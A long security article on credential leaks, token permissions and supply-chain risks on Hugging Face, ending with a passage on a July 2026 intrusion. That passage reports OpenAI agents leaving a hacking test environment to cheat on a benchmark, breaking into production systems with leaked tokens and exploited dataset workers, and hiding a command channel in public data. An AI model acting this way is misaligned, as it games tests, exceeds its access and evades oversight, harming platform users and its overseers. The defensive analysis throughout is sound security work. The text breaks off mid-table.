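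| Stage | Where the secret is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The settings page | The owner and the platform's web servers |
| Storage | The platform's database, ideally encrypted | Anyone who can get the platform to decrypt it |
| Injection | An environment variable or a request | The systems that start or call the application |
| Running process | Memory, in plain text | All code in the application, including its dependencies |
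| Logs | Plain text, if the program prints it | The owner, the platform and sometimes other users |
| Published files | Source code, datasets or container images | Everyone who can download them |

### Why encryption in storage isn't enough

A language model company accepts a request only if it includes a valid key. The application must send the key exactly as the company issued it, so the platform has to decrypt the key before the application can use it.

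Encrypting stored secrets still prevents some thefts. With a key management service, the platform keeps its encryption keys apart from the data and controls which programs may request decryption, so a thief who copies the database or an old backup gets only encrypted text. But an intruder on a machine that is allowed to request decryption can get the plain text, and hostile code inside the application can read the secret directly, because the platform has already decrypted it for the application.

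People who write an application's dependencies can get code into it, and the malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026 searched for this kind of credential. Visitors can too, if the application inserts their text into a command. Gu and colleagues used software to flag 1,442 places where this might happen, then checked 300 by hand and confirmed 83, which suggests that about 400 of the 1,442 are real flaws. They also found 139,475 applications with a version of Gradio that has a known flaw of this type, although a version number doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit a particular application.

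A user who duplicates a Space and fills in the missing secrets gives them to code that somebody else wrote. Gu and colleagues counted 23,533 duplicated Spaces on Hugging Face. They also found 27 applications with backdoors, and a user had duplicated one of these, including its backdoor, into a second account. All three platforms let applications open web connections to any address, so code that can read a secret can usually send it elsewhere.

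### Secrets in logs

A running program writes messages to a log, which its developer reads to find faults. Developers often print a program's settings to the log while testing and then forget to remove that code. GitHub Actions replaces registered secrets in its logs with a placeholder. Hugging Face did this only for its own tokens, so a database password or an OpenAI key appeared in full in the logs.

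The Hugging Face website shows the log button only to a Space's developers, but Gu and colleagues found that other users could still read the logs of public Spaces. On Replicate, reading an application's logs required a random 26-character identifier. The researchers obtained logs for 3,772 applications there and did not confirm any leaked secrets. ModelScope restricted logs to administrators. When the researchers wrote their paper, Hugging Face had fixed several of the problems they reported, but not the log exposure.

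Their software flagged 936 Spaces that received secrets in the recommended way and then seemed to write them to the log. The researchers checked 500 and confirmed 94. Many of the false alarms printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed the key only after an error. If the sample is representative, the number of Spaces with a real leak among those flagged is

936 × 94 ÷ 500 ≈ 176.

The estimated 176 is a small share of the 132,853 Spaces with secrets, but the researchers also checked 100 applications that the software hadn't flagged, from a group they considered especially risky, and found two more leaks. They take this as a sign that they missed little. But about 30,000 unflagged applications both used secrets and wrote logs, and a 2% rate among them would mean about 600 further leaks, more than three times the first estimate. Two cases are too few for a firm figure, and the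 rate may be lower outside the risky group, but 176 shouldn't be treated as an upper limit.

Visitors' secrets can leak too. Gu and colleagues identified 9,372 applications that logged what users typed. Most of the logged text was prompts, but 138 applications logged credentials such as OpenAI keys, and 62 logged medical details. Someone who pastes a key into a stranger's Space can't tell whether it will be logged unless they read the code.

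### The May 2024 disclosure

The leaks above start with a mistake in one application, but one incident involved the platform itself. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (31 May 2024) reported that the company had detected unauthorized access to its Spaces platform earlier that week and suspected that someone could have accessed "a subset of Spaces' secrets".

The company revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed their owners. It could cancel only tokens it had issued, not an Amazon key or a database password, so it advised users to replace any key or token themselves. It also recommended fine-grained tokens, which let owners choose what each token is allowed to do.

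In the days before the announcement, Hugging Face had also removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations, which made it easier to trace who had done what. It had added a key management service for Spaces secrets and improved its ability to find and invalidate leaked tokens. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published the cause or the number of users affected. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reported that the company had not answered its questions by press time. TechTarget inferred that the scope was potentially large because the advice went to all users, but a company that doesn't yet know what an intruder took would give the same advice after a small theft. The new key management service might suggest that the weakness was in storage,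 but companies often tighten several things at once after an intrusion. Wiz had shown earlier that year that a Space's build could reach other customers' images, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention that work.

Some later accounts state the suspicion as fact. Gu and colleagues write that the access compromised multiple users' secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle credentials, more carefully treats the incident as evidence that a platform detected access involving its store of secrets and handled them as potentially exposed. It adds that this doesn't establish that anyone took or abused every secret. Hugging Face's own wording supports this more careful reading.

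### Lasso Security's count in 2023

TechTarget called this the second exposure of Hugging Face tokens in six months. In the earlier one, the owners had published the tokens themselves, usually by writing them into source code.

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for strings formatted like Hugging Face tokens. GitHub's search returned only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so the researchers ran many narrower searches. They then sent each token to a Hugging Face service that returns the token's account and permissions.

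The service accepted 1,681 tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of the tokens, 655 had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' repositories. To demonstrate this access, the researchers created an empty model repository under Meta's Llama account. They didn't alter a published model, so the millions of downloads they mention show how far an attack could have spread, as do HiddenLayer's figures for the conversion bot.

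They also found that a type of token Hugging Face had declared obsolete could still read private repositories. The company had blocked it in the client library, but the server still accepted it. The researchers modified their copy of the library and downloaded a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face then fixed the server. Many of the organisations revoked their tokens on the day Lanyado reported them.

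### Scanning 7.6 petabytes of public datasets

Lasso looked for one company's tokens, but Truffle Security, which makes the scanning tool TruffleHog, later looked for many kinds of credentials in every public dataset on Hugging Face. Ayrey (2026) reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

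A credential counted as "working" if the service that issued it still accepted it. For credentials with potentially serious effects, the researchers then requested only metadata, such as the size of a database. They report that they did not read database rows, list the names of stored files, download anything or make changes.

Successful logins are stronger evidence of leaked secrets than a count of strings that look like passwords. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* points out that security vendors' counts depend on what their detectors recognise and how they treat duplicates. Truffle Security sells protection against leaks, so it benefits from a large number, but a successful login is unlikely to be a false alarm.

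Most of the leaked credentials give access to very little, but a few give access to a great deal, so a successful login doesn't show how much a credential can do. Of the Amazon keys, 3,343 passed an identity check, but only 907 (27%) could list the owner's storage areas. Of 6,802 credentials for MongoDB, a common database, 6,121 still connected. Half of the database clusters held 2.8 MB or less, and many had names typical of tutorials, but the largest held 617.7 GB, so an average size would be misleading.

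The most alarming case is a credential with access to 393 GB of personal data, which Ayrey estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population. That would be about 300 million of 8.2 billion people, with roughly 1,300 bytes each. This is enough for a name, an address and a few other facts, so the two figures are compatible. Ayrey leaves the details of the case to a later article.

An attacker could use some of the credentials to alter software that other people install. The scan found 223 GitHub tokens with full write access to repositories, 318 Docker Hub tokens that could upload container images and 237 Hugging Face tokens with write permission. These were about 0.35% of the total. One such token may matter more than the credentials for thousands of tutorial databases if its owner maintains popular software. The researchers also checked for live PyPI credentials and found none.

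The total doesn't show that Hugging Face's own systems leaked, or that anyone had misused the credentials. Datasets for training language models contain text and code from across the internet, including credentials that other people exposed by mistake. In one case, someone at a Brazilian lending company pasted code with an Amazon key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of a public research dataset, and about 18 copies of it ended up on the Hub. Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* describes a similar problem in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and doesn't blame the archive for keys that website owners had already exposed.

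Lasso's count of 1,681 and Truffle Security's count of 221,303 can't be used to measure growth in leaks, because Lasso counted only Hugging Face tokens, mostly in code, while Truffle Security counted many kinds of credentials and searched only datasets. Truffle Security's count also leaves out private datasets and most of the places that Gu and colleagues searched. Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different tokens written into the files of 4,846 applications. Some were in container images, where an owner who checks only the source code won't notice them. An official Replicate application included a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's account, and the same token was in the images of 76 other applications.

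### The Gradio login flaw

A library can leak a token even if the owner keeps it out of every file and log. Gradio lets developers add a button that lets visitors log in with their Hugging Face accounts. The button starts a real login in a Space, but elsewhere, such as on a developer's laptop, Gradio simulated the login so the developer could test the page.

The simulated login needed an account, so it used the one already set up on the machine. According to *Gradio*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, the server fetched its own Hugging Face token and put it in the visitor's session cookie, which is stored in the browser. The cookie was signed but not encrypted, so the visitor could read the token. This does little harm on a laptop, where the developer and the visitor are the same person. But if the developer made the application available over the network, any visitor could obtain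 the developer's token.

The flaw affected only Gradio applications that ran outside Spaces, used the login feature, had a Hugging Face token on the machine and could be reached by outsiders over the network. It was present from version 4.16.0 until version 6.6.0 fixed it. Tenable reported it on 11 February 2026 and learned of the fix a week later.

Tenable rates the flaw as high severity, GitHub's *GHSA-H3H8-3V2V-RG7M* (2026) rates it as low, and *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026), from the public software-flaw database OSV, rates it as medium, at 5.9 out of 10. Much of the gap comes from the scores for loss of confidentiality. GitHub scores this loss as none, which is hard to defend for a flaw whose main effect is to disclose a credential. OSV scores it as high but also rates the attack as difficult because of the conditions it needs. Medium seems fair for the average installation, but for a developer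 whose token can change a popular model, the result could be as serious as a stolen publishing password.

### Scanning without revocation

Hugging Face announced in 2024 that it would use TruffleHog to scan every new or changed file that users upload. If the scanner finds a credential and the issuing service accepts it, Hugging Face emails the user. A failed check doesn't prove that a credential is invalid, because the issuing service may be unavailable.

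The email works best when the person who uploaded the file also owns the secret. Someone who uploads a dataset of scraped web pages can delete a stranger's Amazon key from it but can't cancel the key. Deleting the key from one dataset also leaves the other copies in place, such as the 18 copies of the chatbot conversation.

Gu and colleagues found 2,934 different tokens in the source code of Spaces despite this scanning, which they attribute to gaps in detection. But the scanner may have detected some of these tokens and their owners may have ignored the warnings. Gu and colleagues couldn't distinguish these cases from missed tokens because they couldn't see Hugging Face's emails.

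GitHub goes further with push protection, which blocks an upload when it recognises a credential. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognised types reach public code. But when the credentials were tested in July 2026, about eleven months after the code snapshot was complete, 51.8% of those that still worked were of types that GitHub's check doesn't recognise. Blocking also does nothing about credentials that are already public, and the median working credential had been public for 784 days.

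Secrets are easier to detect in logs. A scanner can only use an unfamiliar string's format to infer whether it is a password, but the platform that supplied a secret to an application has its exact value and can mask it wherever it appears. A program could still print the secret in an altered form, but masking would hide secrets printed by ordinary debugging lines, which caused many of the leaks in Spaces.

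Revoking a leaked credential makes every copy useless at once. Only the service that issued the credential can revoke it, so a platform that finds somebody else's key has to notify the issuer or the owner. Owners often do nothing. In August 2026, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* retested 10,616 leaked Amazon keys that had all worked when the company first found them. 88% still worked, and the median age of those keys was five years.

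Automatically revoking a leaked key can break a running service without warning. The owner of a hospital's booking system, for example, might prefer to have a day to replace the key, but anyone else who has found it could use it during that day. Immediate revocation is the better default for a key that can change widely used software, because the harm would fall on people who had no part in the mistake. For a key to a small test database, an email and a deadline may be enough.

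Hugging Face can revoke its own leaked tokens without waiting for another company. Lanyado urged it to do so in 2023, when GitHub already revoked its own, and Hugging Face reported progress in its 2024 disclosure. The 237 write tokens in Ayrey's results show that it still missed some. Ayrey shared the findings with Hugging Face before publication, so those tokens may no longer work.

### Credentials that expire

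A credential that expires automatically stops working even if nobody notices that it leaked. An expert quoted in ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found* recommends replacing permanent machine-to-machine secrets with systems that issue short-lived tokens. As with PyPI's Trusted Publishing, the application would prove its identity and get a credential that expires after, for example, an hour.

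The median working credential in Truffle Security's GitHub scan had been public for 784 days. A credential that expired after one hour would have been useless for all but the first hour of that time, so expiry is very effective against old keys in code, logs and datasets.

Short-lived credentials offer much less protection against an intruder who, like the researchers at PyTorch, can run code where the credential is used, because that code can also request the next one. They also require a party, usually the platform, to vouch for the application's identity. The owner no longer has to protect a permanent key but relies more on the platform's identity system. Many smaller services offer only permanent keys.

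### Keeping the secret out of the application

The owner can instead put the secret in a separate program called a broker. The application sends its request to the broker without a key. The broker checks the request, adds the key, contacts the outside service and returns the answer. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests a similar arrangement for AI agents, with credentials in a vault outside the process that the language model controls.

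Suppose a Space normally uses $5 of language model calls a day, and its broker caps spending at $20 a day and contacts only that service. An intruder who controls the Space for three days can spend up to $60, and loses that access once the owner rebuilds the Space and removes the flaw. If the key had been in an environment variable, the intruder could have copied it on the first day and kept using it elsewhere, up to any limit the model's provider set, until somebody revoked it.

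The broker can still become a confused deputy. If it accepts any database query, an intruder can copy the whole database without seeing the password. It should permit only what the application needs, such as fetching one visitor's conversation at a time. It also has to remove the key from error messages before passing them on.

The separation also has to work in practice. At Replicate it didn't, because the model and its supervising program shared a network. A broker with keys for many services is also a more valuable target than any one application. LiteLLM can serve as this kind of broker, so a malicious release can reach every key its owner has stored in it. A short broker program with few dependencies is easier to protect.

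For a hobbyist's demonstration with a $10 spending limit, protecting the key may not justify the trouble of a second program. The separation is much easier to justify on machines that open strangers' files. According to Elastic, the attacker in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face ran code in a worker that processed an untrusted dataset, then harvested credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, as the company had two years earlier.

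Some Spaces can run without the owner's key. Hugging Face lets a Space ask visitors to log in and pay for model use through their own accounts. An attacker who breaks into such a Space finds no permanent model key belonging to the owner, but each visitor has to trust the Space with permission to spend their money.

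## Access tokens, write permissions and account names

The damage a leaked token can do depends on its permissions. Whenever a program requests or tries to change a file on the Hub, the platform has to establish who is making the request (authentication), what that account may do (authorization) and which repository the requested name refers to (naming). Any one of these can fail while the other two work.

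Authentication fails when someone uses a stolen token and the Hub identifies them as the owner, even though it then applies the owner's permissions correctly and to the right repository. Authorization fails when an organisation gives an intern permission to change every model it publishes and the intern, using a genuine login, overwrites the wrong one. Naming fails when an attacker's repository has a name that used to belong to someone else. The attacker logs in to their own account and changes only their own repository, but other people's software still requests it by that name.

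### Token types and organisation roles

Users choose among three types of token, according to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*.

| Token type | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Everything its owner can read, including private repositories | Nothing |
| Write | Everything its owner can read | Every repository its owner can change |
| Fine-grained | What the owner selects | What the owner selects |

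A token never gives its holder more rights than its owner has. It can be used to change a repository only if the token covers that repository and the owner may change it. A write token covers every repository, so the set it can change grows whenever the owner creates a repository or joins another project, while a fine-grained token for one model continues to cover only that model.

Within an organisation, W depends on the member's role. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists five:

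- `no_access` makes someone a member without opening any of the organisation's repositories to them.
- `read` lets them read the repositories.
- `contributor` also lets them create repositories and change the ones they created.
- `write` lets them change, rename or delete every repository.
- `admin` also lets them manage members and settings.

Moving a repository to another organisation requires the `admin` role in the one it leaves, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. Organisations on paid plans can group repositories and give each member a separate role in each group, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*. A member with `no_access` overall and `write` in one group can work on a single project without seeing the organisation's other private repositories.

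### What a thief gets from one leaked token

Suppose a researcher has 12 repositories of her own and belongs to three organisations. She needs a token for a program that publishes one of her lab's models. The table compares an ordinary write token with a fine-grained token for that model alone.

| Where | Repositories | Her role | Write token can change | One-repository token can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
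| Her own account | 12 | Owner | 12 | 0 |
| University lab | 60 | `write` | 60 | 1 |
| Research consortium | 150 | `contributor`, created 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Former employer | 40 | `read` | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 262 | | 77 | 1 |

Anyone who obtains the write token can alter 77 repositories, compared with one for the narrow token, and can read every private repository among the 262, including her former employer's.

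Counting repositories can exaggerate the benefit of a narrow token. Suppose the 77 repositories get 1,000,000 downloads a month, and the lab's best-known model accounts for 900,000 of them. If the program publishes that model, the narrow token reduces the number of exposed repositories by 98.7% but the number of exposed downloads by only 10%, so the lab still has to guard the token closely.

On the Enterprise plan, one of the lab's administrators can revoke the researcher's token after a leak, but according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, this ends its access only to that organisation. The thief could still alter the other 17 repositories. Anyone who has the token can invalidate it everywhere by submitting it to Hugging Face, even without any rights over the account. A security company that finds hundreds of leaked tokens can therefore cancel them in one batch without waiting for their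 owners to act. Hugging Face then emails each owner. It sends the submitter the same reply whether or not a token exists, so nobody can use the service to test guesses.

### Gated models and rights over pull requests

Users can download a gated model only after they log in and share their username and email address with its authors. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the Hub approves every request automatically by default, so the gate mainly gives the authors a list of who has access. Authors can switch to manual approval to choose their users, and they can withdraw access later, although that doesn't remove copies already downloaded. Access goes to individuals, never to whole organisations. Hugging Face's *Document org-member gating option for gated repos*, a recent addition to the documentation, describes a setting that also applies the gate to most members of the organisation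 that owns the model.

Gating controls who can read a model but doesn't protect its contents from being changed, and it can add a risk. Some authors use a program to approve access requests, for example after a user has paid, and Hugging Face requires that program to hold a token with write access to the repository. A script that only needs to check payments may then also be able to replace the weights.

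People without write access to a repository can open pull requests, but those with it can lock the discussion, edit other people's comments and hide comments permanently. An edited comment keeps a visible history, but nobody can read a hidden one again. An intruder with these rights could replace a model's weights and then hide the comments in which users warn each other, much as the intruder at LiteLLM closed the public report of the malware. Owners can turn off pull requests, but the same setting turns off discussions, so users also lose a place to post warnings.

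### Letting a build system log in without a stored token

In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced its own version of PyPI's Trusted Publishing, announced in Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes the exchange:

1. The owner of a model registers an outside build, for example by entering the name of a GitHub repository and, optionally, a branch and a workflow file.
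2. When the build runs, GitHub issues a signed statement that describes the job.
3. The job sends this statement to the Hub and specifies which repository it wants to change.
4. The Hub checks the signature and compares the details with the owner's entry. If they match exactly, it returns a token that works for one hour and for that repository only.

If the researcher's program used this system, a thief who copied its token could access only one repository, for at most an hour. Builds that only download can use a separate version, which gives them a token that can download gated models but can't change anything or read private repositories.

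The owner now relies on GitHub and on everyone who can influence the registered workflow. PyPI's *Security model* warns that weaknesses in such workflows "can be equivalent to credential compromise", and the attack on elementary-data is an example. Owners can reduce this risk by registering the branch and workflow as well as the repository, which Hugging Face recommends but doesn't require.

Anyone with the `write` role on a repository can register a build for it. An intruder who controls a member's account for ten minutes could register their own build and keep publishing after the member has replaced every token. Hugging Face logs each new registration, so owners cleaning up after a break-in should check that log as well as their tokens.

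### Do people use narrow permissions?

Narrow permissions only help if people choose them, and many may not. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application and fine-grained tokens for anything in production, so someone with ten applications has to create, label and replace ten tokens. People in a hurry will also tend to grant more permissions than they need, because a missing permission makes the program fail immediately, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble until the token leaks.

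A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *What boxes to check to access hugging face tokens*, shows how this happens. A user who didn't know which permissions to select was advised to use a read token when unsure. A read token prevents tampering, but it also opens all the private repositories its owner can read. For people who prefer a fine-grained token for gated models, the advice was to also tick access to everything under their own account, though downloading somebody else's model shouldn't require that.

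In July 2026, Hugging Face added permission presets for fine-grained tokens. Its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists them as Read-Only, Inference, Write, CI/CD and Full Access. The presets make a suitable token quicker to create, but they also let a user create a fine-grained token with full access in a few clicks, so a token's type is a poor guide to how much it exposes.

By default, an organisation accepts tokens of every type. On paid plans, administrators can accept only fine-grained tokens, but a fine-grained token with broad permissions still satisfies that rule. They can also require approval for each token, which gives somebody a chance to question an overly broad one. The Hub skips this step for tokens that administrators create for themselves, although those can do the most damage.

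Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published figures on how many tokens are fine-grained or how much access users give them. The closest evidence is Lanyado's 2023 count, in which 39% of the leaked tokens had write permission. Leaked tokens may come from users who are less careful than average, and the count is three years old, so it can't establish how users set permissions today.

The objection is strongest for a hobbyist with two public models, because a write token exposes almost the same things as a narrow one. It is much weaker for the researcher above, who can protect 76 repositories with a few minutes' work. Hugging Face can also reduce the burden by choosing safer defaults. According to Hugging Face, its command-line tool now logs users in through the browser and saves a token that expires unless they keep using it. Users get this protection without having to choose permissions,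 though expiry only limits how long a stolen token works and doesn't narrow what it can access.

### When someone else registers an abandoned name

Even perfect control of tokens would not protect a user whose software downloads from the wrong repository. Every model's name on the Hub starts with an account name, and account names can pass from one owner to another.

The security company Legit Security tested this in 2023 by renaming its own account from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account". The Hub redirected requests for the old name to the new one but also let anyone register the old name, according to Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023). The Information reported Hugging Face's response that it automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets when developers renamed them, which left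 less popular names open to registration.

Two years later, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that many names were still available. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, use an invented company, DentalAI, to explain the problem. Its model, toothfAIry, finds cavities in dental images. In their example, clinics and software developers have written the name `DentalAI/toothfAIry` into their programs.

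If DentalAI deletes its account, those programs stop working because the Hub can no longer find the model. The account name becomes available again, so an attacker can register it and upload a different model called toothfAIry. The programs then start working again, but they load the attacker's file.

In the other scenario, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one. The Hub redirects requests for the old names, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. When an attacker registers DentalAI and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the Hub delivers the attacker's version. This is more dangerous because users never see an outage that might lead them to investigate.

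In both versions, the attacker logs in with their own credentials and is authorized to upload to the account. Any care the user took in choosing DentalAI no longer protects them after the change of owner. A program that requests one exact revision is safer, because the download fails if the attacker's repository lacks that commit. Hugging Face recommended this in 2023, according to Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*.

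### How the cloud catalogues responded

Large cloud companies offer catalogues of models that customers can deploy in a few clicks, and many of those models come from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano searched the catalogues for models whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts.

| Catalogue | What the researchers did | What they reached | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Registered a deleted author's name and uploaded a model that ran their code | The container serving the model, which had limited access to Google's cloud | Daily scans that block models with missing authors |
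| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | The same | The machine serving the model, with that machine's permissions in the customer's Azure environment | No specific fix |
| Kaggle, owned by Google | Found several models open to the same attack | Nothing; they reported no takeover | No specific fix |

The researchers deployed the altered models themselves and then removed the malicious code, so the tests show that the attack works but not that criminals have used it. In Vertex AI, a green tick beside a model means Google has verified that the model can be deployed there. The verification does not cover who controls the author's account today, although a customer could easily take the tick as a sign of safety. A search of GitHub also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose account names were available.

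Google began its daily scans after the researchers reported the problem in February 2025. The scans protect customers from names that nobody has taken yet. But if a scan checks only whether the author exists, an attacker can pass it by registering the name before the next scan. A stronger check would record the account's permanent internal number, if the Hub provides one, and block the model if the number behind the name changes.

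Saraf and Balassiano also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix by either company and write that the risk still exists. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* likewise mentions only Google's change.

Microsoft has since introduced an arrangement that would make the attack harder, although nobody has presented it as a response to the study. In a preview that Hugging Face (2026) described in July, Microsoft copies the weights of selected models from the Hub once, stores them in Azure and deploys them from there. An attacker who later registers an abandoned name can't affect the stored copy. The risk is now that an attacker controls the repository when Microsoft copies the weights. Microsoft validates the weights against the model's published description, but if that description comes from the same repository, the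 attacker can write a matching one. The collection also accepts only safetensors files and excludes models that need unreviewed code, which would have kept out the kind of model the researchers used.

Hugging Face could solve most of the problem by never releasing an account name. This would disadvantage people who want a name that somebody registered years ago and barely used, and owners who delete an account and later change their minds. A milder rule would release the account name but block any model name that the old account had used. Someone new could then register DentalAI but could not publish a model called toothfAIry under it. Storing the names of 3 million models at 50 bytes each would take only 150 MB. Hugging Face would need a way to let genuine owners return, which would probably take staff time.

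### A familiar name and 244,000 downloads

Attackers can use a similar account name, if it is convincing enough, instead of waiting for the original to become available. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The attackers had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, but changed the instructions to tell users to run a program from the repository. On Windows, that program fetched software that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

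The main visible difference was the account name, "Open-OSS", which sounds like a plausible account for a company's open-source work, though it isn't a misspelling of OpenAI. A safe weights format would not have helped, because users ran the malicious program themselves.

The repository also looked popular. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly" inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names with a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names with an adjective, a noun and four digits. These accounts gave 98.5% of the likes. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people ran the program. Hugging Face removed the repository after the report.

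Download counts are easy to inflate because the Hub counts requests. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that each request for certain files, often the small configuration file, counts as a download. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for details such as a file's size without fetching its contents. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the figures count repeated downloads by the same user separately.

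To reach 244,000 in 18 hours, a program would have to send

244,000 ÷ 64,800 seconds ≈ 3.8 requests a second,

which one ordinary computer can manage. Whether the attackers did this is unknown, and Hugging Face may filter out some suspicious traffic. A contributor to the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* suggests that corrections of this kind might explain why some totals fall, but says that outsiders can't tell.

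Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly. It treats everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Under that rule, one address could add at most 216 downloads in 18 hours, and an attacker would need about 1,130 addresses to reach 244,000. Criminals can rent that many, so the rule would make the count more expensive to inflate but not reliable. It would also undercount downloads from universities and companies where many people share one address.

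Download counts can mislead even when nobody inflates them deliberately. If a company's automatic tests request a model 1,000 times a day, they add about 30,000 downloads a month, though they may serve perhaps a dozen people. Publishers on Hugging Face's most expensive plan can buy detailed records that help them distinguish users from repeated requests, but someone deciding whether to trust the model sees only the total.

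A high download count built up over years is still some evidence, since many people have had time to notice a problem, but those people used earlier versions of the files. A thief with the researcher's write token could replace the weights of her lab's best-known model, and the next visitor would still see its 900,000 downloads from the past month.

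## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The models ran as agents, programs in which a language model chooses each action and carries it out. Over a few days, they used leaked user tokens, an automatic data service, machine credentials, a signing key and a build pipeline, and they reached customers' data. Researchers had tested most of these methods one at a time in earlier years, usually stopping before they reached anyone's data.

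Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

### Five days of recovered actions

Hugging Face published a short notice on 16 July and a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI later published a technical report. According to the extracts in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It includes only the actions that investigators could recover, largely from the agents' logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base.

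The count also includes actions the agents took before they entered Hugging Face's infrastructure. They spent roughly two and a half of the four and a half days inside it, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. About 44% of the total fell on 11 July, a Saturday. Most of the actions led nowhere, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

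### How a dataset preview became a way in

On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the Hub. According to OpenAI, the agent confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents. The find wasn't unusual, since Truffle Security's scan of public datasets turned up 237 working Hugging Face tokens with write permission.

Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, but opening an account was an obstacle for the agents. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that they tried to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep automated visitors from registering. The stolen credentials were useful because an agent with a leaked token did not need to register.

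The intrusion came through the service that reads uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. Programs called workers do this automatically, in pods on a production cluster. On 11 July, an agent published a dataset designed to exploit the worker that opened it.

The agents used three kinds of flaw, the first of which was a file disclosure. HDF5, a format for scientific data, lets a file store its raw numbers in other files and record their locations. The worker checked web addresses against an approved list but did not check locations on its own disk, so a dataset could make it return its own private files, including production credentials, as if they were data. At this point the agents had not yet run any code on Hugging Face's machines. The worker was a confused deputy, because it used its own access to read files for an uploader who had no access to them.

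The second flaw was a template injection. A dataset's configuration could contain a template, which is text with blanks that the program fills in by evaluating small expressions. The worker evaluated these expressions without a sandbox, so the agents could make it run code of their choice. The third flaw was a heap over-read, in which a program returns memory next to the data it should return.

OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 production workers. The agents installed a small program that checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new instructions and uploaded the results there. Hugging Face's defenders would have had little reason to suspect this traffic to the platform's own storage. noze points out that channels built on well-known public services don't trigger alarms based on an address's reputation.

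The workers' credentials also gave access to other customers' private data. One agent used one of these credentials to read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset, and another copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. The workers presumably had such broad access because they had to process many people's datasets. A credential that worked only for the dataset being processed, and expired within a few minutes, would have exposed much less.

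Chizhik (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Hacked* that both of the main flaws came from convenience features, and concludes that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs to apply the same controls as on a build machine. The argument is sound, but an operator might miss the point because people think of programs as running models and Spaces but only reading datasets. Safetensors, the main protection against hostile models, made no difference because the attack involved no model weights.

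The three-part design for a conversion bot would also suit dataset previews. If the program that opens the dataset had run without credentials or a network connection, the file disclosure would have revealed little of value, and the injected code could not have fetched instructions.

### From one worker to several clusters

Once they could run code, the agents rarely needed another software flaw. Instead, they took a series of steps using credentials that the systems were built to accept, according to trackr.live and noze.

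| What the agents obtained | What it let them do | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| A node's cloud credentials | Act as that machine in the cluster | Pods could reach the metadata service |
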